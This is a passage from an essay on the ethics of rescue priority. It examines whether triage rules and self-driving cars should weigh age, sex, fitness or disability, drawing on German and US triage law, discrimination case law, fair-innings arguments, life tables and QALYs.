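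The bill awkwardly named age and frailty as examples of criteria that do not affect short-term survival, although they sometimes do. The sensible reading is that a doctor could consider an old man's weak heart if it lowered his chances of short-term survival, but could not give him lower priority for being eighty-five. BAGSO, an association of older people's organisations, defended the section as protection against generalising from age.

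The bill also required two experienced specialists to examine the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third joined them and the majority decided. If a patient had a disability, the specialists had to consider the assessment of someone with relevant expertise. They also had to record their reasons, which makes it easier to find out later whether a forbidden feature influenced the choice.

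Fourteen doctors challenged the section with support from the Marburger Bund, the German doctors' union. On 23 September 2025, the Constitutional Court declared it void in a decision published that November. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025), the Court found that the section interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it because the constitution leaves such rules to the sixteen states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The Court did not decide whether the short-term survival criterion or the ban on taking a bed from a patient was acceptable in substance.

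The decision therefore does not justify using age or disability in triage. The duty to protect disabled people and the Court's 2021 reasoning about short-term and long-term survival still stand, but no federal statute puts them into effect any longer. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, criticises the Court for telling the federal legislature that it had failed in its duty and then, four years later, that it lacked the power to pass such a law. Each state could pass a law like section 5c, and in April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat was still urging the states to do so, with the same rules throughout Germany.

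### The American rule on medical treatment

American states had their own plans for rationing ventilators. In a plan published in 2010, Alabama described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. In April 2020, after complaints and a federal civil rights inquiry, the state agreed not to use the plan.

In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The rule applied to hospitals that receive money from the department, which nearly all do. It barred them from denying or limiting treatment because of stereotypes about a patient's disability, because the patient would be a burden on others, or because they considered a disabled person's life worth less. Hospitals also could not ration care with any method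 that gives extra years of life a lower value because the patient is disabled, as some uses of quality-of-life weights do.

Unlike section 5c, the department's rule did not prescribe one criterion for everyone. A doctor could still refuse treatment for a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason, for example because it would not work for this patient. The rule was thus mostly about the reasons for a decision, which are hard to prove. A doctor who thinks little of disabled people's lives can write in the file that the treatment had poor prospects. A formula is easier to check, because anyone who can see the weights can tell whether it discounts a disabled patient's years. The department's approach therefore suits a scoring rule built from crowd judgments, provided its builders publish the weights.

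### Public support as a defence

Several defendants have argued in court that they were only following other people's preferences. In 1967 Pan American World Airways refused to hire Celio Diaz as a flight attendant because it hired only women for the job. The airline argued that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women, and the trial judge accepted its evidence and ruled in its favour. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1971. It reasoned that customers' prejudices were a large part of what the Civil Rights Act was meant to overcome, so they could not make the discrimination lawful. The court would consider customers' preferences only if the business could not otherwise perform its main function. Pan American's was to transport passengers safely, which it could still do if it hired men.

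In *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom* (1999), Britain defended its ban on gay people in the armed forces by relying on a survey in which most of the service personnel who took part opposed lifting the ban. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to private life. It held that a heterosexual majority's negative attitudes could not by themselves justify the ban, just as similar attitudes towards people of another race could not.

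A formal vote does not make a rule lawful either. In 1962, Colorado's voters approved a plan that gave some districts far more state senate seats than their population warranted, and rejected an alternative based on population. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1964, because a majority cannot vote away an individual's constitutional rights.

Public opinion has counted less directly. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the Strasbourg court accepted that Ireland's abortion restrictions served the legitimate aim of protecting morals, and inferred the Irish people's moral views partly from referendums. Two of the three applicants lost. But the case was about private life, not discrimination, and the Court did not treat the public's views as sufficient on their own. Agreement between states can also strengthen protection. The German triage order cites a Strasbourg judgment that relied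 on a European and worldwide consensus to protect disabled people from discrimination, although Article 14 does not name disability.

Public support can help show that a state has a legitimate aim, or lead judges to give the state some leeway. But in the discrimination cases described here, it did not by itself excuse unequal treatment. The crowd's preference for women in the Moral Machine is weaker evidence than the airline had, since most people chose equal treatment when researchers gave them that option.

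### What the lists prove

An engineer cannot settle which features are illegitimate by looking them up in anti-discrimination law, because its lists grew largely out of campaigns by people whom law and custom had excluded, and have changed as those campaigns succeeded. The European Convention dates from 1950 and names neither age nor disability. Germany added disability to its Basic Law only in 1994, though a woman's wheelchair was no better a reason to let her die before then.

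A feature missing from the law's list of protected characteristics can still be illegitimate to use. If a private hospital in Britain auctioned its last ventilator, the losing bidder could not claim wealth discrimination under the Equality Act. In *Kaltoft* (2014), the Court of Justice held that EU employment law contains no general ban on discriminating against obese people, though obesity may amount to a disability if it limits someone at work for a long time. The preference of Moral Machine respondents for fit characters over large ones would likewise face no general ban. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an algorithm can also unfairly sort people into new classes that match no protected characteristic. For example, a car that had learned from a crowd to spare people with briefcases might not break any anti-discrimination law.

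A feature protected by anti-discrimination law can still be morally relevant. Many countries offered Covid-19 vaccines to the oldest people first because the disease was far more likely to kill them, so age mattered. These laws also bind only some decision-makers. If the owner of Taurek's drug gave it to a friend instead of a stranger of another religion, no employment or services law would apply to him, but a public hospital that did this would be in serious trouble.

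Still, the lists are better evidence than this might suggest, because sex, race and religion appear in nearly all of them, in countries with different histories, and legislatures adopted them after long public argument. An engineer who defends a preference for women by saying that the public wants it has to explain why answers on a website should count for more than laws the public's representatives passed. This reply is weaker for age, since the same laws often allow different treatment by age when there is a good reason. The lists offer hardly any guidance on fault, because nobody has campaigned for a law against discrimination towards people who cross on red.

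## Age

Like anti-discrimination law, the crowd was more lenient about age than about sex. The Moral Machine's sliders confirmed the preference for the young, but when given the option, most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age. An engineer who wants to use age can therefore claim real public support, but hardly a mandate. She still has to explain why age should matter, and there are four main arguments that it does.

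### Four arguments for saving the younger person

The simplest argument for favouring younger people is that they have more years to gain. It assumes that a longer extension of life is a larger benefit, that a rescuer who cannot save everyone should provide the larger benefit, and that the younger of two people usually has more years left. Age matters only in the last assumption, as evidence of how many years remain. *Healthcare Priorities*, which examines whether doctors should prefer young patients to old ones, calls this the efficiency justification. In intensive care, old age can also be evidence that treatment is less likely to work.

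The fair-innings argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket, is based on how many years people have already had. John Harris, who later attacked the Moral Machine, discussed it in his book *The Value of Life* (1985), and the economist Alan Williams gave it a measurable form. *Intergenerational Equity* (Williams, 1997) explains the idea that everyone has a claim to a normal span of health, traditionally seventy years. Anyone who dies sooner has lost out, and anyone who lives longer is "living on borrowed time". If a rescuer should favour people who would otherwise get less than their share, she should usually favour the younger person. Williams accepted that this disadvantages old people more than efficiency alone would, and *One and done?* quotes him asking for "self-restraint by us elderly".

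A fair innings can be a threshold or a scale. If it is a threshold at seventy, a thirty-year-old and a fifty-year-old would both miss it by dying now, so neither has priority. Williams preferred a scale, which gives more priority to people who would die further short of a normal lifespan. If that lifespan is seventy years, the thirty-year-old would fall forty years short and the fifty-year-old twenty, so the thirty-year-old has priority.

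*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) proposes a more complicated scheme, the complete lives system, for sharing out organs, vaccines and other scarce treatments. It combines priority for the young with four other principles: prognosis, saving the most lives, lotteries between roughly equal patients and, in public health emergencies, a patient's usefulness in saving others. The aim is for as many people as possible to live through all the stages of a life. Priority rises through childhood, is highest between about fifteen and forty, and then falls. Infants rank below young adults because young adults have developed personalities and unfinished plans, and because other people have already put years of care and education into them.

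Norman Daniels, a political philosopher, starts from the fact that everyone ages, as the US Supreme Court did in Murgia's case. A policy that puts forty-year-olds ahead of eighty-year-olds therefore need not treat anyone worse than anyone else over a whole life. This removes an objection to favouring the young but gives no reason to do it, because a policy of always saving the older person would also treat everyone alike over a whole life. Daniels therefore adds that a prudent person who had to spread a limited amount of life-saving care over her own life would put more of it into the early years, since that improves her chances of ever becoming old.

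### Where the arguments part company

All four arguments support saving a healthy twenty-year-old over a healthy eighty-year-old. They lead to different conclusions in the cases below, where the rescuer knows how long each person would live if saved.

| Choice, with years to gain | More years to gain | Fair innings, on Williams's scale | Complete lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-month-old (80) or a twenty-year-old (60) | The infant | The infant | The twenty-year-old |
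| A forty-year-old with heart disease (10) or a fit seventy-two-year-old (20) | The seventy-two-year-old | The forty-year-old | No clear answer |
| One twenty-year-old (60) or three seventy-year-olds (10 each) | The twenty-year-old | The twenty-year-old | No clear answer |

Daniels's argument has no column because it is a way to assess a policy over a lifetime, not to compare two individuals. A planner who wanted only to live as many years as possible would protect herself most in infancy, while one who wanted to finish what she had started might prefer the most protection at twenty.

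The complete lives system gives no clear answer in two of the cases because its principles conflict. Youngest-first favours the forty-year-old, while prognosis favours the seventy-two-year-old. Persad and colleagues use the third case themselves and say it is unclear how to weigh one long life against three short extensions. They describe their system as a framework, not an algorithm. A hospital committee can work with that, but an engineer would have to supply the missing weights.

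The choice between the infant and the twenty-year-old divides the public as well. Moral Machine visitors spared the baby in the stroller more readily than any other character, whereas Persad and colleagues cite surveys in which people thought an adolescent's death worse than an infant's. Their appeal to investment is weaker for a poor adolescent who has received less care and schooling than a rich one. They say the two should rank equally because what matters is the investment each was entitled to. But care that nobody gave her cannot be wasted if she dies, so the case for putting her before an infant has to rest mostly on her personality and plans. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel replied in *Standing By Our Principles* (2010) to two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, who also put adolescents before infants but for a different reason.

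The crowd's weight for age does not distinguish between these arguments. A car that copies it would therefore apply it when choosing between the fit seventy-two-year-old and the sick forty-year-old, where the arguments favour different people.

### Why the World Health Organization dropped its age weights

The World Health Organization used to weight years of life by age in its main measure of the harm that disease does, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). The DALY adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, scaled by severity. According to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which led a later revision, the value of a year in the original version rose until the age of twenty-two and then fell steadily. The designers' reason was that the well-being of some age groups is "instrumental in making society flourish". Persad and colleagues,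 who quote this passage, object that the same reasoning would make a year of a productive worker's life count for more than a year of anyone else's.

*WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011* (Mathers and Stevens, 2013) lists the number of years that the measure assigned to a death at each age. The old version, which weighted years by age and discounted future years by 3 per cent a year, assigned 33 years to the death of a newborn boy and 34 to that of a man in his early twenties. Without either adjustment, the figures were 80 and 58. The age weights therefore explain only part of the change.

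In 2011, the researchers revising the DALY consulted twenty-one philosophers, ethicists and economists. They then limited the measure to lost health and excluded the social value of that health. Mathers and Stevens report that the age weights became difficult to justify under this definition, and WHO dropped them too. Another proposal was to give less weight to deaths around the time of birth, on the ground that a baby acquires its full potential for life only gradually. IHME's researchers answered that such considerations belong in a society's priorities, not in a measure of health.

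WHO did not conclude that age is irrelevant to whom a doctor should save. Its revised table still assigns about 70 lost years to a death in the early twenties and 21 to a death in the early seventies. But WHO now separates the estimate of how many years of life a death takes away from the judgment about whose years matter more. Anyone can check the estimate against mortality data, but the judgment needs a moral defence. The crowd's weight for age mixes the two, much as the old DALY did.

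### Objections from the old

If cars always spare the younger person, old people may conclude that society thinks less of their lives. Persad and colleagues reply that giving sixty-five-year-olds low priority would be ageist if the reason were a stereotype, but not if the reason were that they have already had more years. This is a good answer on Eidelson's account of disrespect, since a rescuer can give the older person's interests full weight and still find that the younger one has a stronger claim.

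It is less convincing on Hellman's account, where the social meaning of the treatment matters more than the reasoning behind it. Grimley Evans (1997), a professor of geriatric medicine, wrote in *The rationing debate* that Britain's National Health Service gave older people substandard treatment for heart attacks and poorer cancer care than it gave the young. Old people in a society that already neglects them could reasonably see a rule against them as further neglect. *In defence of ageism* (Shaw, 1994) agrees that doctors were already rationing by age, but defends this as just and argues that they should do it openly. Openness would at least let old people contest the rule, which is hard to do when doctors ration by unspoken habit.

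A different objection is that everyone has the same thing to lose, the rest of their life. Harris wrote that "each person's desire to stay alive should be regarded as of the same importance". A woman of seventy-five may want her ten remaining years as much as a man of twenty-five wants his fifty. Health economists use a measure that partly reflects this idea, called proportional shortfall, which gives priority according to the share of their remaining healthy life that people would lose. An illness that takes thirty of a young man's sixty remaining years gives him a shortfall of 50 per cent. But when a car is about to kill one of two people, each could lose all their remaining years, so the shortfall is 100 per cent for both and neither has priority.

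The objection goes too far if it makes the strength of a claim depend on how much someone wants to live, because a depressed twenty-year-old would then have a weak claim to rescue. Most people would also choose fifty more years of life over ten, so the size of the benefit seems to matter. Still, a larger benefit for one person does not show that a rescuer owes that person more. The fair-innings argument is stronger here because it depends on one person having had far less life than the other, even if both value their lives equally. Rivlin (2000) rejects this argument too, concluding in *Why the fair innings argument is not persuasive* that it cannot justify denying treatment to elderly patients.

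Age is also a rough guide to how good someone's life has been. Williams himself treated age at death as only a first approximation, since quality of life matters as well as length. A seventy-year-old woman who has been seriously ill since childhood may have had less of a fair innings than a fifty-year-old man who has always been healthy. *Healthcare Priorities* argues that fairness therefore cannot justify low priority for "the old" as a group, because their lives have differed so much. It leaves a limited role for giving priority to infants and children, who are always among those who have had least. A doctor may know something of a patient's history, but a car can detect at most that one pedestrian is a child and the other is not.

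### People who are already old when the rule begins

Daniels's argument works only for people who live under the same rule from childhood. Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health*, explains that Daniels distinguishes fairness between age groups from fairness between birth cohorts (people born in the same period). A policy can be fair between the young and the old in general but unfair to people born in 1950 if it starts when they are seventy-six, because they bear its burden in old age without having had its advantage when they were young.

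We can work out the size of this unfairness in an invented country where a million people are born every year. Each year, in a hundred emergencies, a car must kill either a twenty-year-old or a sixty-year-old. Everyone else lives to eighty. The table follows the people born in one year through life, ignoring the tiny effect of earlier deaths on later numbers.

| What the cars do | Killed at twenty | Killed at sixty | Years of life lost |
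|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin throughout | 50 | 50 | 4,000 |
| Spare the younger person throughout | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Toss a coin until this group is forty, then spare the younger person | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

People who grow up with the rule do better than they would with a coin toss. Just as many of them die, but the fifty who would have died at twenty under the coin toss live to sixty. A prudent planner would choose the rule for herself and reject the opposite one, under which a hundred people would die at twenty, losing 6,000 years of life between them. People who were forty when the rule began do worse than if either the rule or the coin toss had applied throughout their lives.

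A rule favouring the young fails the equal-risk test that the German Ethics Commission applied to programs that minimise the number of victims. Taken literally, the test requires a program to reduce every road user's risk equally, but this rule doubles the risk to sixty-year-olds and leaves the total number of deaths unchanged. The rule also fails the weaker version, under which most people must gain and total deaths must fall. It would pass only a test that counts years of life instead of deaths, measures them over whole lives, and leaves out everyone who was already grown up when the rule began. A preference for women would fail even that test, because men would never be in the favoured group.

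Supporters of fair innings can reply that older people have already had the years the rule is meant to secure for others, whether or not the rule helped them get there. This reply works for someone of eighty-five, but the sixty-year-olds in the example have not reached seventy, so they also lose out by the argument's own standard. A hospital could phase the rule in by date of birth, so that nobody loses priority in old age without having had it when young, but a car cannot detect a pedestrian's date of birth. The rule would also have to last for most of a lifetime to deliver what Daniels promises, and a manufacturer can change a car's software overnight.

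### Surveys and triage guidelines

Surveys in health care suggest that many people care about more than the number of years at stake. *Age in the Time of COVID-19* reports a Swedish study in which people were willing, on average, to sacrifice thirty-five seventy-year-olds to save one thirty-year-old. If the thirty-year-old has fifty years left and each seventy-year-old has fifteen, years alone would justify a ratio of just over three to one. A few extreme answers can raise such an average, but the gap is very large. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that in studies using hypothetical scenarios, people's choices fitted fair innings better than proportional shortfall or priority for the most severely ill.

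Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016), in *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, tested the appeal of extra years of life separately from age. They recruited people online, mostly in the United States, and 109 finished the questionnaire. Participants imagined a hospital with one intensive-care bed and two newborns who needed it. The babies differed in their chance of survival, life expectancy, future disability or cost of treatment. Participants could admit the baby with the better outlook, admit the other or toss a coin.

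In every scenario except one, most participants chose the baby with the better outlook or the cheaper treatment. The exception was a choice between a baby who would live for forty years and one who would live for forty-one, where two thirds preferred to toss a coin. The share who chose the baby with the higher chance of survival was 52.7 per cent when the chances were 49 and 51 per cent, and 93 per cent when they were 20 and 60 per cent.

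For disability, by contrast, support for the less disabled baby did not vary significantly with the size of the difference. When one baby would have a moderate disability and the other a severe one, 80 per cent chose the baby with the moderate disability and 16 per cent chose a coin toss. The answers hardly changed when Arora and colleagues repeated this question and one about survival from behind a veil of ignorance, asking participants to choose a policy without knowing which baby would be their own.

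At the end, participants had to send a lifeboat either to five drowning people or to one, a version of Taurek's problem. Arora and colleagues report answers from ninety people, of whom eighty-eight saved the five and two tossed a coin. Savulescu and colleagues later gave the result as 107 out of 109, which does not match the original paper.

The study is small, and the researchers warn that the answers may be first reactions that would change with more thought. They chose newborns partly to keep age out of the comparison. The results therefore support counting the years each person stands to gain, at least when the difference is not trivial, but they cannot show whether people would favour a child over a pensioner because the child has lived less.

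During the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors expected to run out of beds, professional bodies that knew the arguments still disagreed about whether age should break a tie between patients. *Systemising triage*, which compares guidelines from several countries, reports that only a few adopted the fair innings criterion. The intensive-care society of Australia and New Zealand put younger patients first because they had lived through fewer stages of life, but only when patients had similar clinical priority. The Canadian Medical Association made a similar suggestion, and Pakistan's bioethics committee specified five age ranges to compare. Belgium's bioethics committee explicitly rejected the criterion, as did Spain's health ministry, which considered it a violation of equal human dignity.

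### Whether only a large gap should count

Savulescu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a car might save a ten-year-old before an eighty-year-old but toss a coin between a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old. They base this partly on the coin tosses in the lifeboat study. But that study compared newborns whose life expectancies differed by one year in forty, so it provides little evidence about a ten-year difference in age, let alone about where a large gap begins.

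Better reasons support the compromise. A prediction of who will live longer is often wrong when two people are close in age, but seldom when one is ten and the other eighty. People close in age also have nearly equal claims, which makes a lottery suitable. A large gap makes the four arguments more likely to agree, provided that the younger person is not an infant or seriously ill. The compromise even helps with the generation that is already old, because people who lose to a child seventy years younger have had a fair innings by almost anyone's count.

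Any fixed gap treats people just either side of it very differently. If the gap is forty years, a ten-year-old has the same chance of being saved as a forty-nine-year-old, but is always saved ahead of a fifty-one-year-old. The rule also gives odd results with three people. Suppose patients of twenty, forty-five and seventy need the same bed. The twenty-year-old and the forty-five-year-old are close enough in age for a lottery, and so are the forty-five-year-old and the seventy-year-old, but the twenty-year-old takes priority over the seventy-year-old. A three-way lottery ignores that priority, while excluding the seventy-year-old gives her no chance against the forty-five-year-old, whose claim was supposed to equal hers.

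A weighted lottery would avoid the sudden jump. The older person's chance could fall gradually, from 50 per cent when the two are the same age to perhaps 10 per cent when they are seventy years apart. Persad and colleagues' curve already expresses priority as a chance of receiving treatment. They consider age a practical criterion because hospitals can check it quickly on identity documents. A car would have to guess age from height, posture and gait, and under the lottery every error would change somebody's chance of survival.

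A hospital can defensibly use a large difference in age to break ties between patients with similar chances of survival, and could phase the rule in by date of birth. The case for using age in self-driving cars is much weaker, because their sensors could at most reliably tell children from adults, and sparing the child would still not reduce the number of deaths. To use even that distinction, a maker would need better evidence of public support than the Moral Machine provides.

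## Sex, physical fitness and disability

A man and a woman of forty have lived equally long, so the fair-innings argument gives no reason to favour either. Visitors to the Moral Machine still slightly favoured the woman. None of the three theories that Savulescu and colleagues consulted supports this preference, and nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's studies abandoned it when they could ask for equal treatment. Anyone who wants to keep the preference needs another reason, of which custom is the most familiar.

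### Women and children first

Sailors know the custom of saving women and children first as the Birkenhead drill, after a British troopship that sank off South Africa in 1852 while the soldiers stood back to let them into a boat. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* uses the Titanic as a statistical example to examine how far that ship's crew followed the drill. More than two thirds of the people on board died, most of them men, but far more men than women were on board, so the comparison must use survival rates. About three quarters of the women survived, compared with about a fifth of the men.

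The Titanic was unusual. In 2012 the Swedish economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson compared eighteen shipwrecks and found that women had generally survived less often than men. People seem to have admired the custom of saving women first more than they followed it. They also admired it as a sacrifice that men made themselves. Even the soldiers on the Birkenhead, who were under orders, had joined the army. A car that spares women imposes that sacrifice on men.

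*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* reports that in a crush at a Who concert, men tried to help women more than women tried to help men, and that in a supper club fire, elderly and infirm people got more help than the able-bodied. The helpers at the fire were presumably responding to who could not get out alone. If men help women for the same reason, the custom is based on need rather than sex. Need could justify braking earlier for someone who moves slowly, but it cannot decide between two pedestrians when a car will certainly hit one of them.

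Another defence is that women are owed compensation for past disadvantage, some of which has been deadly. *How Women Were Affected by the Tsunami* cites an Oxfam survey which found that the tsunami of December 2004 killed four times as many women as men in parts of Indonesia, Sri Lanka and India. Many women stayed behind to look for their children, and many could not swim or climb trees.

Saving a woman at a crossing does not help the women who drowned, and the man who dies in her place may have gained nothing from their disadvantage. It is also unclear which disadvantages should count. Men are about three times as likely as women to die in road crashes, according to the World Health Organization, and they have shorter lives in most countries, so compensation based on either measure would go to men.

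Compensation does not explain the crowd's preference for women very well either. Sophos (2018), a security company whose blog quotes the Moral Machine paper, reports that this preference was stronger in countries where women have better health and survival, and weaker where female infanticide and the selective abortion of girls are more common. If visitors had wanted to make up for women's disadvantages, we would expect the opposite. But a comparison of countries cannot show what any single visitor was thinking.

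### Pregnancy

Visitors spared the pregnant woman more readily than any other adult. Awad and colleagues added her mainly for variety and did not link her to any of their nine factors.

The best reason for sparing a pregnant woman is the number of lives at stake. People who regard a foetus as a person count two lives, and those who give it a lesser value, perhaps one that grows during the pregnancy, still count more than her life alone. Both have the same reason to save her before a woman who is not pregnant as before a man, so pregnancy cannot support a general preference for women.

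A car would struggle to apply even this reason, because its sensors could at most detect a pedestrian's large belly. Under the crowd's weights, she would gain priority if the software classified her as pregnant and lose priority if it classified her as large.

### How life expectancy brings sex back

An engineer who has removed sex from a car's software can easily put it back by accident. Suppose she wants the car to save whoever has more years left to live, and she takes those years from an official life table. Statistical agencies usually publish separate tables for men and women as well as a pooled one. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives these averages for remaining years of life:

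| Age | Men | Women | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.4 | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| 40 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 41.0 |
| 65 | 18.4 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| 80 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If she uses the separate tables, the car will save a woman over a man of the same age, at every age in the table. It will even save a woman of forty-four, who has 39.2 years left, over a man of forty, who has 39.0. British figures have the same effect. *National life tables* (2025), from the UK's Office for National Statistics, gives women of sixty-five another 21.2 years and men 18.7.

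With the pooled table, the man and the woman of forty both have 41.0 years left, so the car can choose between them at random. The woman of forty-four now has 37.4 years left, so the car favours the man of forty over her.

Pooling loses some expected years of life. In a hundred accidents where either a man or a woman can be saved, both aged forty, always saving the woman would preserve 4,290 years on average, and tossing a coin would preserve 4,095. The coin toss loses about two years per accident, although just as many people survive.

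Anyone who thinks those two years justify using sex will find it hard to rule out race and wealth. In the tables Arias and colleagues publish by race, a non-Hispanic white man of forty can expect 38.9 more years and a non-Hispanic black man 35.4, which is nearly as large a gap as the one between the sexes. A non-Hispanic Asian woman of fifty, who can expect 38.8, would be saved before the black man of forty. The King's Fund, an English health think tank, reports that boys born in the least deprived tenth of England can expect to live 10.4 years longer than boys born in the most deprived tenth. Hardly anyone would let a car choose its victims from such tables, but the differences are as real as those between men and women.

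Sex is also a proxy for other factors, as Advocate General Kokott argued about insurance in the Test-Achats case. Women's advantage in life expectancy in the United States grew from 2.0 years in 1900 to 7.8 in 1975. Arias and colleagues attribute the growth to heart disease and lung cancer among men, who had taken up smoking early and in large numbers. The gap has since narrowed to 4.9 years. If decisions about whom to save used separate life tables for men and women, a man who has never smoked would die partly because other men smoked, though a doctor could at least ask him whether he smokes.

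An engineer's choice of which years the rule counts can even change which sex it favours. In the least deprived tenth of England, a newborn girl can expect to live 86.4 years and a boy 83.6, but she can expect 68.5 years in good health and he can expect 69.2. Counting every year equally favours the girl by 2.8 years, while counting only healthy years favours the boy by 0.7. If a year in poor health counts for half a healthy one, the girl is ahead by about one year.

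### Chance of survival, length of life and quality of life

Health economists use a similar compromise, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). To calculate QALYs, they multiply the years a person spends in a state of health by a weight for the quality of that state, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. One way to find the weight is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who thinks eight healthy years are as good as ten years of blindness gives blindness a weight of 0.8. Another is to ask people to imagine a gamble between full health and immediate death, and say what chance of full health would make the gamble as good as staying in that state.

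A hospital that wants to take health into account could consider a patient's chance of surviving the emergency, how long she would live afterwards, or how good her quality of life would be. These criteria can favour different patients. In this invented example, one intensive-care bed is free and two patients will die without it.

| | Wheelchair user | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with the bed | 70% | 60% |
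| Years of life after survival | 30 | 35 |
| Quality weight | 0.8 | 1 |
| Expected years | 21 | 21 |
| Expected QALYs | 16.8 | 21 |

If the hospital compares chances of survival, the wheelchair user gets the intensive care bed. If it compares expected years of life, the two patients are tied. If it compares quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the other patient gets the bed and she dies. QALYs count each year of her life as 0.8 of a year because she uses a wheelchair, not because of her illness or how well intensive care would work.

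*Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (Nielsen, 2025) shows the same effect in groups. A health service can afford only one of two treatments, each of which would save ten people. The first group includes one disabled person and the second includes five. Disabled patients would live another fifteen years, with each year weighted at 0.8 for quality of life, and the others would live another twenty in full health. Treating the first group produces 192 QALYs and treating the second produces 160. The disabled patients' shorter lives account for 20 QALYs of the difference, and the quality weight accounts for the other 12.

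The crowd's preference for fit characters over large ones is hard to defend on any of these grounds. Moral Machine visitors knew that everyone the car hit would die and everyone else would live, so fitness could not affect anybody's chance of survival. Visitors may have taken fitness as a sign of a longer or healthier life, but a drawing of someone's build is poor evidence of either. The most common slider setting treated fit and large characters equally, so an engineer can leave fitness out without overruling the public.

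### Double jeopardy

John Harris made the best-known objection to ranking patients by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in a 1987 article, "QALYfying the Value of Life". He called the problem double jeopardy, after the legal rule against trying someone twice for the same offence. He argued that a disabled woman has already suffered one misfortune, and that a hospital inflicts a second and far worse one if it refuses to save her because her disability makes her years count for less.

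*Refined utilitarianism in practice*, on the ethics of Britain's National Health Service, adds that such a ranking undermines utilitarians' own claim to count everyone equally. Utilitarians can answer that a QALY counts the same whoever gets it, and the disabled patient just gets fewer. This answer is consistent, but it will hardly satisfy someone who thinks people, rather than QALYs, should count equally.

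Peter Singer and three colleagues replied to Harris in 1995 with a veil-of-ignorance argument. They argued that self-interested people who did not know whether they would be disabled would choose the rule that produces the most QALYs, because it gives each of them the best prospects. Savulescu and colleagues are less sure about milder disabilities. They suggest that someone who did not know whether they would be the blind patient or the sighted one could well prefer a coin toss.

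Defenders of QALYs also point out that if blindness does not make a life worse, there seems little reason to cure it. Nielsen reports a good answer from Frances Kamm. Someone who can have only half of a good may reasonably fight as hard for it as she would for the whole, if the alternative is nothing, and may also risk that half for a chance of the whole. A blind woman can therefore want to live as much as anyone does and still want to be cured.

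But Kamm's argument seems too broad, because it would also stop length of life from counting. Someone with five years left can want those five as much as she would have wanted ten. Nielsen thinks that length should count and quality should not. He holds that outsiders have no authority to judge how much a disability reduces someone's interest in her own life, but that they can recognise that more time is worth more to anybody. He compares two children who want a piano equally. If one could play it for ten years and the other for only one, that is a reason to give it to the first, but which of them plays better makes little difference.

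Nielsen's view still disadvantages people whose disabilities shorten their lives. In his own example, it removes only 12 QALYs of the 32-QALY gap between the groups. Germany's Constitutional Court went further in its triage order by also objecting to comparisons of long-term survival. Nielsen also considers the sceptic's point that nobody sees a reason to prolong a life with no quality at all. If that is right, quality must matter in at least the most extreme cases.

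The philosopher Greg Bognar gives a more practical reply. He says Harris's objection shows how health economists could use QALYs, not how they do. In practice they mostly compare treatments for the same condition, using averages for large groups, and a treatment that passes is available to disabled and non-disabled patients alike. This is largely true of decisions about which drugs to fund. But a triage score ranks the patients themselves, and a car's rule for choosing whom to hit would also rank people. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* (Albertsen, Hallsson and Nielsen, 2025) mentions that during the Covid-19 pandemic Utah recommended excluding patients with advanced neuromuscular diseases from critical care.

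### What the public wants, and what disabled people report

It is unclear whether the public wants disability to count. In the lifeboat study, most participants chose the less disabled newborn, but Albertsen and colleagues got a quite different result when they surveyed 1,100 people in Britain in 2023. Participants in the survey read about Adam and Bob, who both need cataract surgery to save their sight. Bob also has arthritis, and the hospital treats only Adam because treating Bob would be less cost-effective.

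Some participants read no further explanation, while others read that the hospital had emphasised a particular reason, such as Bob's shorter life, his lower quality of life or the higher cost of his operation. They rated how wrong the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rating was between 5.52 and 5.81 whatever the reason. Nielsen's other article cites surveys in which the public thinks it more acceptable to consider length of life than quality of life, but this experiment found no significant difference between the two.

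The ratings were so high that they left little room for the reasons to make a difference. Cataract surgery is also cheap and seldom urgent, so people may have thought the hospital could treat both men. The two studies asked different questions, too. People who must choose between two babies may look for any difference between them, while people who read that a hospital turned Bob away are judging how it treated him. As with the Moral Machine, the preference may depend on how researchers ask about it.

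If people do prefer to save those without disabilities, they may be misjudging how they would feel if they were disabled, a mistake that Savulescu and colleagues describe. Disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, but philosophers disagree about what these reports prove. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that disability makes a life different but not in itself worse, and that much of the disadvantage comes from how society treats disabled people. On her view, the crowd's preference is a prejudice. Others suspect that disabled people report high satisfaction because they have adapted by expecting less.

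But adaptation can also be a real improvement. Someone who loses her sight may learn to read Braille, find work that suits her and take up new interests, so that her life goes better than she feared. Even if she has only lowered her expectations, she would still lose everything she now values if she died. Adaptation may therefore be a reason to prevent blindness, but it is a poor reason to let a blind person die first.

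The crowd may still be right in some cases, because average ratings can hide people in constant pain, and surveys leave out people whose impairments prevent them from answering. But given the ratings, anyone who assumes that a disabled person has less to lose has the burden of proving it. The ratings also give reason to doubt QALY weights that come from surveys of the general public, since a weight of 0.8 for blindness, for example, would be an aggregated judgment made mostly by people who can see.

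### What a doctor can assess and a car cannot

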